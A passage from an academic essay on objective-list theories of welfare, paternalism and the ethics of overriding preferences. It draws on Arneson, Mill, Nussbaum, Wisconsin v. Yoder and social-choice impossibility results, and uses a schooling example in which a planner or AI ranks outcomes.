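*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* describes another problem, that of separating self-interested preferences from other preferences, such as Parfit's wish that the stranger recover. Arneson saw that letting each person decide which of her preferences are self-interested would be circular, because she would need an idea of her welfare that didn't come from her desires. An objective list does not completely remove this problem, since satisfying one's most important desires could be an item on the list, but the problem then affects only that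 item.

In *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction*, Arneson (1999) asks what makes a life best for the person living it, rather than morally best. He notes that a perfectly moral life could be one long series of headaches ending in an early and agonising death. He also denies that a good must be endorsed, enjoyed or even wanted to benefit the person who has it.

Ronald Dworkin held the opposite view. He argued that if a misanthrope thinks other people's love is worthless, their love does not make his life better. He called this the constitutive view and contrasted it with an additive view, on which endorsing a good only increases its benefit. Suppose writing a good poem is worth 10 to a poet and endorsing it would add another 4. On the additive view, the poem improves her life by 14 if she endorses it and by 10 if she doesn't. On the constitutive view, it improves her life by 14 if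 she endorses it and not at all if she doesn't.

Arneson defends the additive view by imagining Samantha, a poet who has written an excellent poem but denies that it has any value because she has unthinkingly accepted a silly theory of art. It would be strange if a bad theory could cancel the benefit of her achievement. A critic could answer that the poem is valuable without being valuable for her. Arneson asks us to compare two lives that differ only in that one contains excellent poetry, and he expects most people to judge that life better for the person living it. The comparison is unlikely to persuade his opponents, because it is easy to confuse admiring a life with thinking it good for the person living it.

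He also considers a weaker requirement, that a good benefits someone only if she has some positive attitude towards it. In this version of the example, Samantha deeply loves someone who loves her back. But she believes, as a Stoic, that attachment makes life worse, and she neither endorses nor wants the relationship. She gets plenty of contentment from other things. Arneson finds it implausible that the love does nothing for her. *The Desirability of the Good* objects that she cannot deeply love the other person unless she somehow endorses the relationship. That seems right. People can disapprove of their own love on principle, but it is hard to see how it could be love without any attraction to the other person.

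### Can something that leaves a person cold be good for her?

Dworkin's view is appealing for the same reason as Railton's claim that whatever is good for a person must engage her in some way. Otherwise, Railton wrote, we would have "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". In support, Heathwood argues that if objective-list theories were true, we could reward someone perfectly well by giving her an objective good she doesn't care about at all, but nobody rewards people this way. The example is strong because rewarding a person seems to involve benefiting her. A defender of objective-list theories could reply that rewards are also meant to please, and that some benefits don't please the person who receives them.

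Fletcher's answer is more ambitious. He accepts that some lists are alienating, such as one on which it is good for people to fill certain social roles however much they loathe them. But every item on his own list includes a positive attitude. Friends are fond of each other, for example, and people achieve only what they aimed at. Nobody could have these goods and be entirely indifferent to them. He can therefore explain why welfare tends to go with positive attitudes without accepting that wanting a thing is enough to make it good. On this view, the stranger's recovery in Parfit's example doesn't make Parfit's life better, because no item on the list includes it.

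*The Desirability of the Good* replies that a person can want her friend to be happy without ever having wanted friendship. Other goods on Fletcher's list raise the same problem. Samantha presumably aimed to write her poem, so it counts as an achievement, although she thinks it worthless. Fletcher himself describes an ascetic who tries to avoid pleasure for fear of angering his god. On Fletcher's view, any pleasure the ascetic does feel is still good for him. Fletcher has shown that his goods always involve some positive attitude, but not that people must care about having them. This may not be enough to answer Railton's worry, since the carpenter who finds chemistry hollow suggests that what is good for a person must engage him more than that.

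Hybrid theories build the demand into welfare itself. Parfit suggested, without committing himself to the view, that enjoyment without a worthwhile object might have little or no value, and so might knowledge without enjoyment, while the two together have a great deal. He was responding to hedonists, who often argue that all the value lies in the enjoyment because knowledge or the awareness of beauty would be worth nothing to someone who didn't enjoy it or want it to continue. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the value of a whole may not be the sum of the values of its parts. Kraut defended something similar in an earlier article, from 1994. As Arneson summarises it, a person living a good life must love something worth caring about and be related to it in the right way.

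Under a hybrid theory, the carpenter need not take up chemistry, and the grass counter gains little from counting. But both of the theory's requirements need defending. Heathwood would object that the counter does benefit from doing what he loves, and Arneson that Samantha does benefit from her poem. Adaptive preferences are also a problem, as they were for Griffin, because schooling would not in itself benefit a woman who has learned not to want it.

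*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* proposes a weaker condition, under which an objective good benefits a person unless she would rationally reject it if she were free of ignorance, cognitive distortion and adaptation to deprivation. Indifference does not count as rejection, so a woman who has never thought about education could still benefit from it. The proposal handles adaptive preferences better than a theory that requires active endorsement.

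However, its treatment of Samantha is hard to follow. It classes her Stoic rejection of love as irrational because her philosophy is mistaken, although its own test of rationality is supposed to depend only on how a person reached her reasons, not on whether they are correct. If Samantha became a Stoic after long and careful thought, her rejection should pass the test. Clara's informed lack of interest in university would then also matter, if she thinks on reflection that studying has no value for her and isn't merely indifferent.

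### Can the goods be weighed against each other?

Even a correct list would not always show which of two lives is better. Heathwood compares the knowledge someone gains from a newspaper article with the freedom she gains each day when speed limits rise. A complete theory should determine which is worth more to her, but some philosophers doubt there is any fact about this. Hedonists can at least try to work out how much pleasure each would bring.

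Fletcher leaves open how much the goods on his list matter relative to one another and whether a good life needs a minimum of some of them. Arneson suggests that a person may need a certain level of subjective satisfaction for her life to be satisfactory overall, however well she does on everything else. Nussbaum treats her capabilities as separate requirements, so more play cannot make up for poor health. These proposals limit how the goods on a list can be combined, but they don't provide a common scale for measuring them.

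A defender of objective lists doesn't need to weigh every good precisely. If one life contains more friendship and more knowledge than another and is otherwise the same, it is better on any list that includes both. Some trade-offs are also obvious. For example, nobody should give up all her friends to learn one trivial fact. But giving full schooling a development score of 8 requires much more than these easy comparisons. If some goods have no common scale, the three development scores in the school example cannot each be a complete measure of a child's welfare.

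### Do people value what is on the lists?

People's own choices might help with the weights. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014) collected 136 aspects of well-being from major works in philosophy, psychology and economics. They then asked about 4,600 people in the United States to choose between pairs of hypothetical options that differed in a few aspects. For example, one option might offer slightly better health and the other slightly more freedom. They randomly varied which aspects differed and by how much, which let them estimate how much each aspect influenced the choices.

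The quantity they estimated was relative marginal utility, or how much a small improvement in one aspect is worth compared with a small improvement in another. For small changes, an index of a person's well-being can then add up the changes in its aspects, each multiplied by its marginal utility:

Δ*u* ≈ Σ (∂*u*/∂*x*ⱼ) Δ*x*ⱼ,

where *u* is her utility and *x*ⱼ is the level of aspect *j*.

Happiness, life satisfaction and health were among the aspects with the most weight, but some that surveys measure less often had at least as much, including the quality of family relationships, financial and physical security, morality and meaning, and freedom of choice. In other questions, respondents voted between policies that would affect everyone in the country. They again gave weight to these aspects, and also to political rights, other people's morality and compassion for the poor. Most of the main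 results held across the demographic and political groups the researchers examined.

These results are some evidence against the charge that objective lists merely reflect the tastes of philosophers. Family relationships, freedom and morality resemble items on the lists, and respondents did not treat happiness or life satisfaction as the only thing that mattered. The evidence has limits even as a measure of what people value. The sample was diverse but not representative, and the main estimates pooled all the respondents. The choices were hypothetical, and people may have favoured answers that sounded respectable. People may also give little weight to a small improvement in something they already have in plenty, although losing it entirely would be a disaster.

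Better surveys would not settle whether the lists are true. Benjamin and colleagues base their index on a theory in which preferences determine welfare, and that theory predicts high weights for friendship or freedom if people want those things. Objective-list theories predict the same if people usually recognise what is good for them, but they are compatible with low weights too, because they allow that people can be wrong about their own good. The respondents also cared about other people's morality, which suggests that their choices reflected more than their own welfare. An average weight for knowledge cannot show whether studying chemistry would benefit a carpenter who neither enjoys it nor uses it.

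## When may a standard override what a person or group wants?

Suppose the carpenter is wrong about chemistry, and his life really would go better if he studied it. It doesn't follow that anyone may make him study it. The first claim is about how his life goes, and the second is about what other people may do to him. Getting from one to the other takes at least four further premises:

- Whoever judges what is good for him is reliable.
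- The good still benefits him when somebody forces it on him.
- The gain is greater than the cost to his autonomy, or control over his own life.
- The judge has the authority to decide for him.

A judge can meet some of these conditions without the others. A surgeon may know which operation a patient needs, and it might work just as well on an unwilling patient, but she has no authority to perform it if the patient is a competent adult who refuses. Parents have the authority to set a child's bedtime even if they are poor judges of how much sleep the child needs.

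### Mill's harm principle

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, never just for the adult's own good. He held something close to a developmental standard of welfare but objected to enforcing it. He appealed to the lasting interests of human beings as creatures capable of progress, and he counted the development of individuality among the main ingredients of well-being, so he did not think that whatever people want is good for them.

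His reasons bear on the first two premises. An adult usually knows his own circumstances better than the public does and cares more about the result, so when the public interferes, it will probably interfere wrongly. People also develop judgement and self-control only by making choices, so an official who makes someone's choices in order to improve his character deprives him of the practice he needs. This is a good argument against running a person's whole life, but a weaker one against a single rule, such as a seat belt law, that leaves him plenty of other decisions to practise on.

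Mill allowed an official to seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called such intervention soft paternalism, because it overrides only choices that are not fully voluntary. He rejected hard paternalism, which overrides voluntary choices as well. Soft paternalism needs no objective standard of welfare, since it relies on what the person would choose if he knew the facts.

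Mill's principle does not protect parents who want to keep their children ignorant. It protects only the freedom of adults, and only where they do not harm others, including their own children. Mill wanted the state to require an education for every child, test children regularly in public examinations, and fine a father if his child failed and he had no good excuse. Parents would still choose the school. So if short schooling left household 1's children below the required standard, Mill would override the household without giving up his objection to paternalism.

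### Can anyone benefit from a good that others force on her?

Dworkin's constitutive view holds that nothing benefits a person unless she endorses it, which would rule out most hard paternalism at the second premise. The political philosopher Will Kymlicka likewise argued that a life goes better only if the person leads it according to her own beliefs about value. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* sets out Hurka's reply. On a strong version of the claim, an unendorsed activity has no value, while on a weak version it only lacks its full value. Hurka argued that only the strong version could show that the state must stay neutral about how people should live, and that this version is implausible in particular cases.

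Suppose a state forces a contented stamp collector to write poetry, and he writes a good poem that he thinks is worthless. Collecting stamps would have been worth 9 to him, 5 for the activity itself and 4 because he endorses it. On the additive view, the poem is worth 10 even though he doesn't endorse it, so he gains 1, but even a small loss of autonomy could cancel that gain. On the constitutive view, the poem is worth nothing to him, so he loses 9. The additive view therefore permits compulsion in principle, but the imposed good has to be much better than what the person would have chosen.

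The answer also depends on whether the good in question can benefit someone who doesn't want it. A vaccine protects even a person who resented having it. Friendship can't be forced, though an official can make two people spend time together. Knowledge falls in between, because a child who hated learning to read can still read for the rest of her life, whereas an adult forced to take a chemistry course may forget it within a month.

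Many people are later glad that someone made them learn to read. This is some evidence that the compulsion benefited them, but compulsion can also produce the approval that seems to justify it. Children taken unwillingly into a sect and raised strictly may grow up to be grateful. Their gratitude would be stronger evidence if they had also learned enough about other ways of life to be able to reject their upbringing.

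### Arneson's defence of hard paternalism

Arneson thinks that Feinberg puts too much weight on whether a choice is voluntary. A driver may know exactly how much a seat belt reduces his risk of dying and still refuse to wear one. His choice is fully voluntary but foolish, and Arneson denies that people have an absolute right to make such choices. A seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates its citizens' religious lives are both paternalistic, but the seat-belt law is far less intrusive.

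Arneson's most striking example is a young man called Tom, who has failed to get a job, or perhaps lost a pet rabbit, and wants to kill himself to express his annoyance. Tom has no mental illness. He knows that he would soon recover and lead a normal life, but he doesn't want that life now. Feinberg's doctrine implies that nobody may stop him. Arneson replies that being alive is normally a precious opportunity and that people have a moral duty to make something of it, for themselves and for others. This duty, he argues, allows the state to stop Tom but not a terminally ill patient who wants to escape great pain, because illness has taken away almost all of the patient's opportunity.

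Most people would agree that someone should stop Tom, though perhaps not for Arneson's reason. Anyone who met a real Tom would doubt that his wish was settled, and a soft paternalist may hold him back long enough to find out. Arneson's doctrine also relies partly on what Tom owes other people, so it doesn't show that Tom's own good would be enough to justify stopping him.

Arneson also argues that paternalism tends to help worse-off people most. Some people gather information, weigh their options and carry out their decisions well, while others do all of this badly, often because of their genes or upbringing. Restrictions help bad choosers more than good choosers, who gain little from them, and bad choosers tend to have worse lives to begin with. If benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, opposition to paternalism starts to look like "an ideology of the good choosers".

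Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule benefits 30 bad choosers by 6 each, harms 70 good choosers by 2 each, and harms everyone by a further 1 through lost autonomy. The bad choosers gain 30 × 5 = 150 and the good choosers lose 70 × 3 = 210, so the total falls by 60. If gains to the bad choosers count double, they contribute 300, and the weighted total rises by 90. The third premise therefore depends on how the judge combines different people's gains and losses, as well as on how much autonomy is worth.

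Arneson also gives reasons for caution about restricting people's choices. Autonomy is on his list of goods, so its loss can outweigh what a restriction achieves. Laws are imprecise and will restrict many people who choose well. Singling out bad choosers would avoid that problem, but it would publicly mark them as inferior and undermine their confidence.

*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* argues that Arneson cannot consistently give the first of these reasons. He defines autonomy as achieving goals that one has adopted after reflection, which brings back the personal endorsement he had said was unnecessary for welfare. The charge of contradiction seems overstated, because one item on a list of goods can involve a person's attitudes without every other item depending on them. But the article is right that weighing autonomy against other goods sets no firm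 limit on overriding what a person wants, since a large enough gain in health or knowledge would always outweigh the loss of autonomy.

The article's own proposal, that a good does not benefit someone who would rationally reject it, does set a limit. The article imagines a state that promotes the nuclear family because close relationships are on the objective list. A citizen who has thought hard about family life and sees no value in that arrangement would not benefit from it, so the state could not claim to be acting for her good. But the proposal does not protect someone who is merely indifferent or lazy. The carpenter might have no principled objection to chemistry and simply prefer softball. It would still be wrong to force him into chemistry, but the reason has to come from outside the theory of welfare.

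### Raz on autonomy as part of the good

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz accepted that governments should help their citizens live good lives, and he made autonomy central to such lives. On his account, a person is autonomous if she has the necessary mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Unlike Arneson's definition, Raz's doesn't refer to her attitude towards particular goals.

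Raz also thought that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue worthwhile things. A government therefore has no reason to preserve bad options merely so that people can reject them. It may subsidise museums and tax gambling. But threatening someone with prison interferes with nearly everything she might do, worthwhile or not, so Raz reached a conclusion close to Mill's harm principle by a different argument. A government that followed him might offer the carpenter free evening classes but would not punish him for staying away.

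Sarah Conly defends coercive paternalism without appealing to an objective standard. As *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* explains, she wants the state to use force where people's choices frustrate their own goals, but not to impose values they don't hold. If a smoker wants a long life more than he wants cigarettes, she would use the law to help him get it. Raz's government, by contrast, acts on an objective standard but mostly avoids force. Thinking that some lives are objectively better than others therefore doesn't commit someone to coercion, and people who defer to others' own aims may still support it.

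### Rawls, Nussbaum and the authority to decide

Rawls was more worried about the state's authority. Even reasonable, well-informed citizens of a free society keep disagreeing about religion and how to live. If the state enforces one view of the good life, it cannot justify its laws to people who reasonably hold another. Rawls therefore gave up comparing how well people's lives go. He proposed that institutions should distribute what he called primary goods: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he described these as things that every rational person wants, whatever else she wants. He later described them as what people need to live as free and equal citizens.

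A planner can distribute primary goods without deciding whether Clara should have gone to university. But these goods are not completely neutral, because a contemplative order has less use for income than a property developer does. Sen objected that people differ in what they can do with the same resources. *Inequality, income, and well-being* (Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert, 2013) gives two examples. Books are no help to someone who was never taught to read, and food nourishes people differently depending on their bodies and their work.

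Nussbaum's capabilities are meant to meet this objection without letting the state choose people's lives for them. Capabilities are opportunities. She distinguishes them from functionings, which are what a person actually does or is. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may be equally malnourished, but only the first could eat. Nussbaum holds that a government should guarantee adults the capabilities on her list and let them decide whether to use them. Ratti and Graves (2025) note in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* that it is not clear how high a level of each capability the government must guarantee. Crocker (2008) writes in *Evaluating Functionings and Capabilities* that Nussbaum wants each government to write the list into its constitution and carry it out through its laws.

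Nussbaum makes an exception for children. She lets the state require the functioning itself, because a child who never goes to school won't have the adult capabilities that schooling provides. She would accept compulsory schooling for Clara at 10 but object to compulsory university at 20. But an attendance law may not be enough. Ratti and Graves imagine a rule that keeps everyone at school until 18 in a place where some neighbourhoods disapprove of educating older girls. The girls might enrol and still gain few of the opportunities the rule was supposed to create.

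The rule for adults fits the view that a good can be real without anyone having the authority to impose it. But Decancq and colleagues point out that judging people only by their opportunities can be harsh. Suppose Bob has every option Ann has and a few more, but chooses badly and ends up with a worse life. A planner who looks only at capabilities will find nothing wrong. An older person's options also depend on what she did when she was young, and it is unclear how long she should bear the consequences of an early mistake. Someone who leaves school at 16 may have had fair opportunities then but have very few at 40.

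One person's opportunities also depend on what others choose. In a small district, a secondary school can stay open only if enough families want full schooling. Nussbaum's rule is therefore hard to apply household by household, because letting some parents decline full schooling may take the choice away from the rest.

### Wisconsin v. Yoder

The United States Supreme Court ruled on a conflict over schooling in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. The Amish fathers Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy withdrew their three children, aged 14 and 15, after the eighth grade. They believed that high school would draw the children into a worldly way of life and endanger the whole family's salvation. A local court fined each father five dollars.

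The Supreme Court sided with the fathers, ruling that Wisconsin had violated their right to practise their religion. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that the state had an interest in preparing children to be citizens and to support themselves. But he thought one or two more years of school would add little for Amish children, who went on to learn farming and household work from adults. Wisconsin argued that some children would leave the community and be unprepared. Burger called this speculative and thought their practical skills and working habits would serve them well. He added that parents with purely philosophical objections to high school would not have won.

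The ruling mostly concerns the third and fourth premises. Burger held that the state's gain was too small to outweigh the parents' religious claim. He did not hold that leaving school at 14 was better for the children, or that a community may set any standard it likes for its children. The parents would have had a much harder case if they had refused to let the children learn to read.

Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the Court had not considered what the children wanted. Frieda Yoder had testified that her own religious beliefs kept her from high school, so Douglas agreed with the decision about her father. Nobody had asked the other children, Barbara Miller and Vernon Yutzy, for their views, and Douglas wanted the lower court to hear from them. He observed that a child might want to be a pianist or an oceanographer, and would have to break with Amish tradition to become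 one. The majority answered that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents and that there was no evidence of disagreement within the families.

Douglas was right that the parents' wishes could not settle what was good for the children, and "no evidence of any disagreement" means little when nobody has asked. But asking the children has limits too. A 14-year-old who has spent her whole life in one community may be unable to say in a courtroom, with her family's way of life at stake, that she wants something else. She may also sincerely want what she has because she knows nothing else. Feinberg proposed that adults hold certain rights in trust for children, so that they reach adulthood with their main options open. This protects a child who doesn't yet know what she wants. But Feinberg doubted that stopping school after eight years rather than ten closed off many careers, so accepting his principle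 would not have decided the case.

### Khader on adaptive preferences

Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about development aid, asks when an outsider may treat someone's preference as a product of deprivation. Many theorists say the outsider may do so when the person lacks autonomy.

Khader rejects that answer in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). Calling deprived people incapable of deciding for themselves invites others to decide for them, and it is often untrue. A woman who gives the best food to her husband and sons may be choosing shrewdly, because her security depends on their goodwill. She may want the food badly and still prefer this arrangement to her other options.

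Khader's own account is perfectionist, since it judges preferences by whether they are compatible with basic flourishing. A preference is inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that work against flourishing, and we would expect that person to give it up in better conditions. Khader wants the idea of flourishing to be minimal, and general enough for people from different cultures to accept after discussing it.

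She also insists on deliberation with the people concerned. An aid worker who suspects that a preference is adaptive has only a hypothesis, so she should ask the women how the practice fits into their lives and what they would change. She may discover that she has misunderstood it. Talking to them makes her judgement more reliable and recognises their authority over their own lives. In the food example, she might also learn that the women need an independent income more than advice on nutrition.

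An aid worker can only partly test Khader's third condition, because she can improve a woman's circumstances but can never give her full information. If the woman keeps her preference once she has her own income, that is good reason to think the aid worker misclassified it. Deliberation can still go wrong. Decancq and colleagues worry that the majority or the most outspoken people may dominate public reasoning about what matters in life. Women, for example, may say little about food at a meeting their husbands attend.

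### Can groups weigh the same goods differently?

Two communities may agree on what is good for people but disagree about how much each good matters. In *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, Pattanaik and Xu (2007) ask whether a measure of living standards can respect such differences. Their principle of minimal relativism requires only a little respect for differences between individuals' evaluations or between communities' norms. It conflicts with dominance, the principle that anyone who has more of every good than another person is better off than that person.

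Suppose Diane lives in a city whose norms favour schooling, and Ruth lives in a farming community whose norms favour communal life. Four possible lives contain these amounts of the two goods:

| Life | Schooling | Communal life |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 8 | 4 |
| *x′* | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| *y* | 4 | 8 |
| *y′* | 3.9 | 7.9 |

By the city's norms, *x* is better than *y*, and by the farming community's norms, *y* is better than *x*. Assume that a small enough loss doesn't reverse either ranking, a condition called continuity. Then:

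1. Diane is better off with *x′* than with *y*, by her community's norms.
2. Diane with *y* is better off than Ruth with *y′*, by dominance.
3. Ruth is better off with *y′* than with *x*, by her community's norms.
4. Ruth with *x* is better off than Diane with *x′*, by dominance.

The comparisons form a circle, so Diane with *x′* would have to be better off than herself. Pattanaik and Xu (2008), in *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions*, prove more generally that no ranking free of such cycles can satisfy dominance and continuity while letting context change how it ranks the same goods. Weymark, in *Conundrums for Nonconsequentialists*, groups this with other results with a similar structure, including some about unanimous preferences.

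The development index in the school example avoids the circle by ignoring local norms. But somebody had to choose its weights, and the theorem doesn't show that those weights are better than Ruth's. A planner who respects both communities' norms must give up the claim that a person with more of everything than another is always better off.

A weaker form of dominance can still support the clearest comparisons. Pattanaik and Xu (2024), in *Multidimensional Well-Being, Deprivation and Inequality*, consider applying dominance only when one person is very well off and the other very badly off. The circle depends on tiny differences, such as 8 against 7.9. If *y* were close to the top on every good and *x′* close to the bottom, no sensible norms would rank *x′* above *y*, and the first step would fail. A planner could then say that a starving, illiterate person is worse off than a healthy, educated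 one in any community, without ranking Ruth against Diane. Measuring opportunities instead of functionings doesn't remove the problem, because Pattanaik and Xu prove a similar result for freedom.

### Overriding a majority and overriding everyone

A community's norms may be the norms of only some of its members. In the school example, households 1 and 2 prefer short schooling to full, while household 3 prefers full. An AI that chose full schooling would override the majority but give household 3 what it wants. It could defend the choice without claiming that the other two households are mistaken about their own good. Whether household 3's gain justifies their losses is a question of fairness between households.

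If household 3 also preferred short schooling, the same choice would override everyone, and the development index would be the only argument for it. The two cases call for different evidence. If Barbara Miller had wanted to go to high school, Wisconsin could have relied on her wishes without needing a theory of the good life. It could also have offered her a place without compelling Frieda Yoder to take one. Giving people separate options is usually the better remedy where it is possible, although a small community may struggle to survive if many of its young people leave.

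A group may seem unanimous even when some members disagree. They may keep quiet for fear of losing their families, and perhaps nobody has asked the children. A planner should therefore give members a safe way to disagree before concluding that they all want the same thing. But he can't assume that a group has secret dissenters just because it rejects his standard, since then no group could ever count as disagreeing with him.

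When a planner overrides every member of a group, the justification rests entirely on the standard. No member supports his judgement, endorses what he imposes or has given him authority, and all of them lose some autonomy. Mill's own record is a warning. He exempted what he called backward societies from his principle and thought despotism legitimate there if it improved the people. That argument suited the British Empire, and Mill worked for its East India Company.

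Very young children have no considered view to override. A state that vaccinates infants against the wishes of every parent acts for people who cannot yet agree or refuse. A group of adults may share a factual mistake, as the women Nussbaum describes in Andhra Pradesh did about their living conditions, and then informing them may be enough, without overriding what they want. The hardest case is a group of informed adults who have considered the standard, had a safe chance to dissent, and all still prefer something else for themselves. They might still be better off under the standard, even if nobody may impose it on them.

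## Can objective standards be squared with unanimous preferences?

Suppose all three households are well informed and free to dissent, and all prefer short schooling to full. A planner who still ranks full schooling higher, because of the development index, violates the Pareto principle that one outcome is socially better than another if everyone prefers it. Even a more modest standard, one that only favours giving people more of things they all want, must sometimes contradict what everyone prefers.

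### More of everything, and nobody wants it

Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, consider allocations, each of which gives every person a bundle of goods. Everyone wants more of every good, but people may differ in how much of one good they would give up for another. The planner wants a social ranking of allocations, in which *x R y* means that *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *x P y* means that *x* is better. For each person *i*, *Pᵢ* is that person's own strict preference between bundles. Two principles look reasonable:

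- **Weak Pareto:** if *xᵢ Pᵢ yᵢ* for every person *i*, then *x P y*.
- **Suppes dominance:** if there is a permutation σ of the people such that *x*(*i*) ≥ *y*(σ(*i*)) for every *i*, then *x R y*.

Under the dominance principle, which comes from the philosopher Patrick Suppes, the planner pairs each bundle in *x* with a different bundle in *y*. If, in every pair, the bundle from *x* contains at least as much of every good, then *x* is at least as good as *y*, regardless of who gets which bundle.

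Fleurbaey and Trannoy's Proposition 5 states that no transitive ranking satisfies both principles once at least two people have different preferences. This holds even for rankings that leave many allocations uncompared. Kenneth Arrow's better-known theorem about combining rankings assumes that people might have almost any preferences, whereas this result requires only that two people's preferences differ.

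An example proves the result for two people. A bundle (*a*, *b*) contains *a* apples and *b* loaves of bread. Person 1 prefers bread and values a bundle at *a* + 3*b*, while person 2 prefers apples and values it at 3*a* + *b*.

| Allocation | Person 1's bundle | Value to person 1 | Person 2's bundle | Value to person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | (10, 2) | 16 | (2, 10) | 16 |
| *y* | (1, 9) | 28 | (9, 1) | 28 |

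Person 1's bundle in *x* contains more of both goods than person 2's bundle in *y* (10 > 9 and 2 > 1), and person 2's bundle in *x* contains more of both than person 1's in *y*. Dominance therefore implies *x R y*. But both people prefer *y* to *x*, so weak Pareto implies *y P x*, and no ranking can include both judgements.

In *x*, each person has the bundle that would suit the other. If they swapped, each would have a bundle worth 32. Suppes dominance doesn't count this as an improvement, because it ranks *x* and the swapped version as equally good. The same difficulty arises for a principle that, unlike Suppes dominance, takes account of who gets what.

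### Transfers from someone who has more of everything

Economists commonly accept the Pigou-Dalton principle, under which moving income from a richer person to a poorer one makes things better, provided the transfer doesn't reverse their positions. Fleurbaey and Trannoy apply it to bundles of goods, requiring the donor to have at least as much of every good as the recipient both before and after the transfer. This is a very cautious form of egalitarianism, since it doesn't apply when one person has more apples and the other more bread.

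Yet it also conflicts with weak Pareto, by the second half of Proposition 5. The invented allocations below, for the same two people, show how. The number after each bundle is its value to the person who has it.

| Allocation | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | (1, 10): 31 | (9, 13): 40 |
| *q* | (4, 11): 37 | (6, 12): 30 |
| *r* | (13, 9): 40 | (10, 1): 31 |
| *s* | (12, 6): 30 | (11, 4): 37 |

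1. In *p*, person 2 has more of both goods. Moving 3 apples and 1 loaf to person 1 produces *q*, so *q* is at least as good as *p*.
2. Both people prefer *p* to *s*, so *p* is better than *s*.
3. In *r*, person 1 has more of both goods. Moving 1 apple and 3 loaves to person 2 produces *s*, so *s* is at least as good as *r*.
4. Both people prefer *r* to *q*, so *r* is better than *q*.

Together these make *q* better than itself.

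The circle resembles Diane and Ruth's and has a similar source. Each person's situation is only slightly worse in *s* than in *p*, judged by his own preferences. But person 2 has more of everything than the other person in *p* and less of everything in *s*. If he was clearly better off in *p*, he may well still be better off in *s*, since neither has lost much. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2011), in *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, accept this consequence and argue that anyone who respects preferences must sometimes count the person with less of every good as better off. Measures that respect preferences, such as equivalent income, do this.

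### Why priority rules go round in circles

A natural response is to put one principle first and use the other only when the first doesn't settle a comparison. The economist Koichi Tadenuma studied rules of this type for a related idea of equity. In the example above, suppose unanimity comes first. Person 1 prefers *q* to *p* and person 2 prefers *p* to *q*, so unanimity doesn't settle that comparison, and the transfer principle puts *q* ahead. It puts *s* ahead of *r* in the same way. Together with the two comparisons that unanimity does settle, these rankings form the same cycle as before. Putting the transfer principle first makes no difference, because no transfer leads from *s* to *p* or from *q* to *r*, so unanimity still decides those two comparisons. Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that with *n* people both rules produce a cycle of *n* + 2 allocations, which here is four.

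Replacing the transfer principle with a numerical index doesn't help either. Suppose a planner follows unanimous preferences where they exist and otherwise chooses the allocation with more food in total. In the first example, *x* contains 24 items and *y* contains 20. Add an allocation *z* that gives person 1 the bundle (1, 15) and person 2 the bundle (3, 3), a total of 22. Person 1 likes *z* best and person 2 likes it least, so the planner uses the totals to rank *x* above *z* and *z* above *y*. But *y* beats *x* by unanimity, which makes the ranking circular. A designer who told an AI to respect unanimous preferences and use the development index whenever people disagreed could also produce a circular ranking, and the AI's choice might then depend on the order in which it compared the options.

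The one exception is when exactly two people divide fixed resources, where the transfer principle is compatible with Pareto. The circle of transfers needs two different totals, since *p* and *q* share out 10 apples and 23 loaves while *r* and *s* share out 23 apples and 10 loaves. With fixed totals, person 2 would have to lose some of every good to move from a division in which he has more of everything to one in which person 1 does, and he would never prefer that.

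The exception is narrow. Suppes dominance still fails with fixed resources, because the two people in *x* can swap bundles without using more food. The conflict with transfers returns when there is a third person, because changing his share changes what is left for the other two. A planner also can't avoid the conflict by considering only small reforms, because it can arise among allocations that are very close together.

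### Other considerations that clash with unanimity

Dominance is only one objective standard, but Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, prove more broadly that any evaluation that gives weight to something other than effects on people's utilities will sometimes conflict with unanimous preferences. The proof rests on assumptions that Kaplow and Shavell (2004) restate in a reply to critics under the same title. The evaluation must assign a real number to every complete description of the world, the number must respond continuously to changes in the amount of at least one good, and everyone must want more of that good.

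The school example illustrates the proof. Suppose a planner scores each outcome by adding the households' preference scores to half their development scores. Each household is equally satisfied with two outcomes, and the preference total is 17 in both. The development totals are 21 and 15, so the planner scores the outcomes 27.5 and 24.5. Now suppose the outcome with less development also gives every household a little money, enough to raise each preference score by 0.1. All three households now prefer that outcome, but its score rises only to 24.8, so the planner still ranks it lower. Because the score is continuous, a small enough sum of money will leave the planner's ranking unchanged, whatever the weights.

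A planner could avoid this conflict by ranking outcomes by total preference satisfaction and using the development index only to break exact ties. Such a rule isn't continuous in the required way, and it never overrides a unanimous preference, but it gives the index almost no influence on the ranking.

Rights cause a similar problem. Amartya Sen proved in "The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal" (1970) that respect for unanimous preferences can conflict with even a very small sphere of personal freedom. In his example, either a prude reads the only copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a less inhibited man reads it, or nobody does. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, because he enjoys the thought of the prude having to, and would least like nobody to read it.

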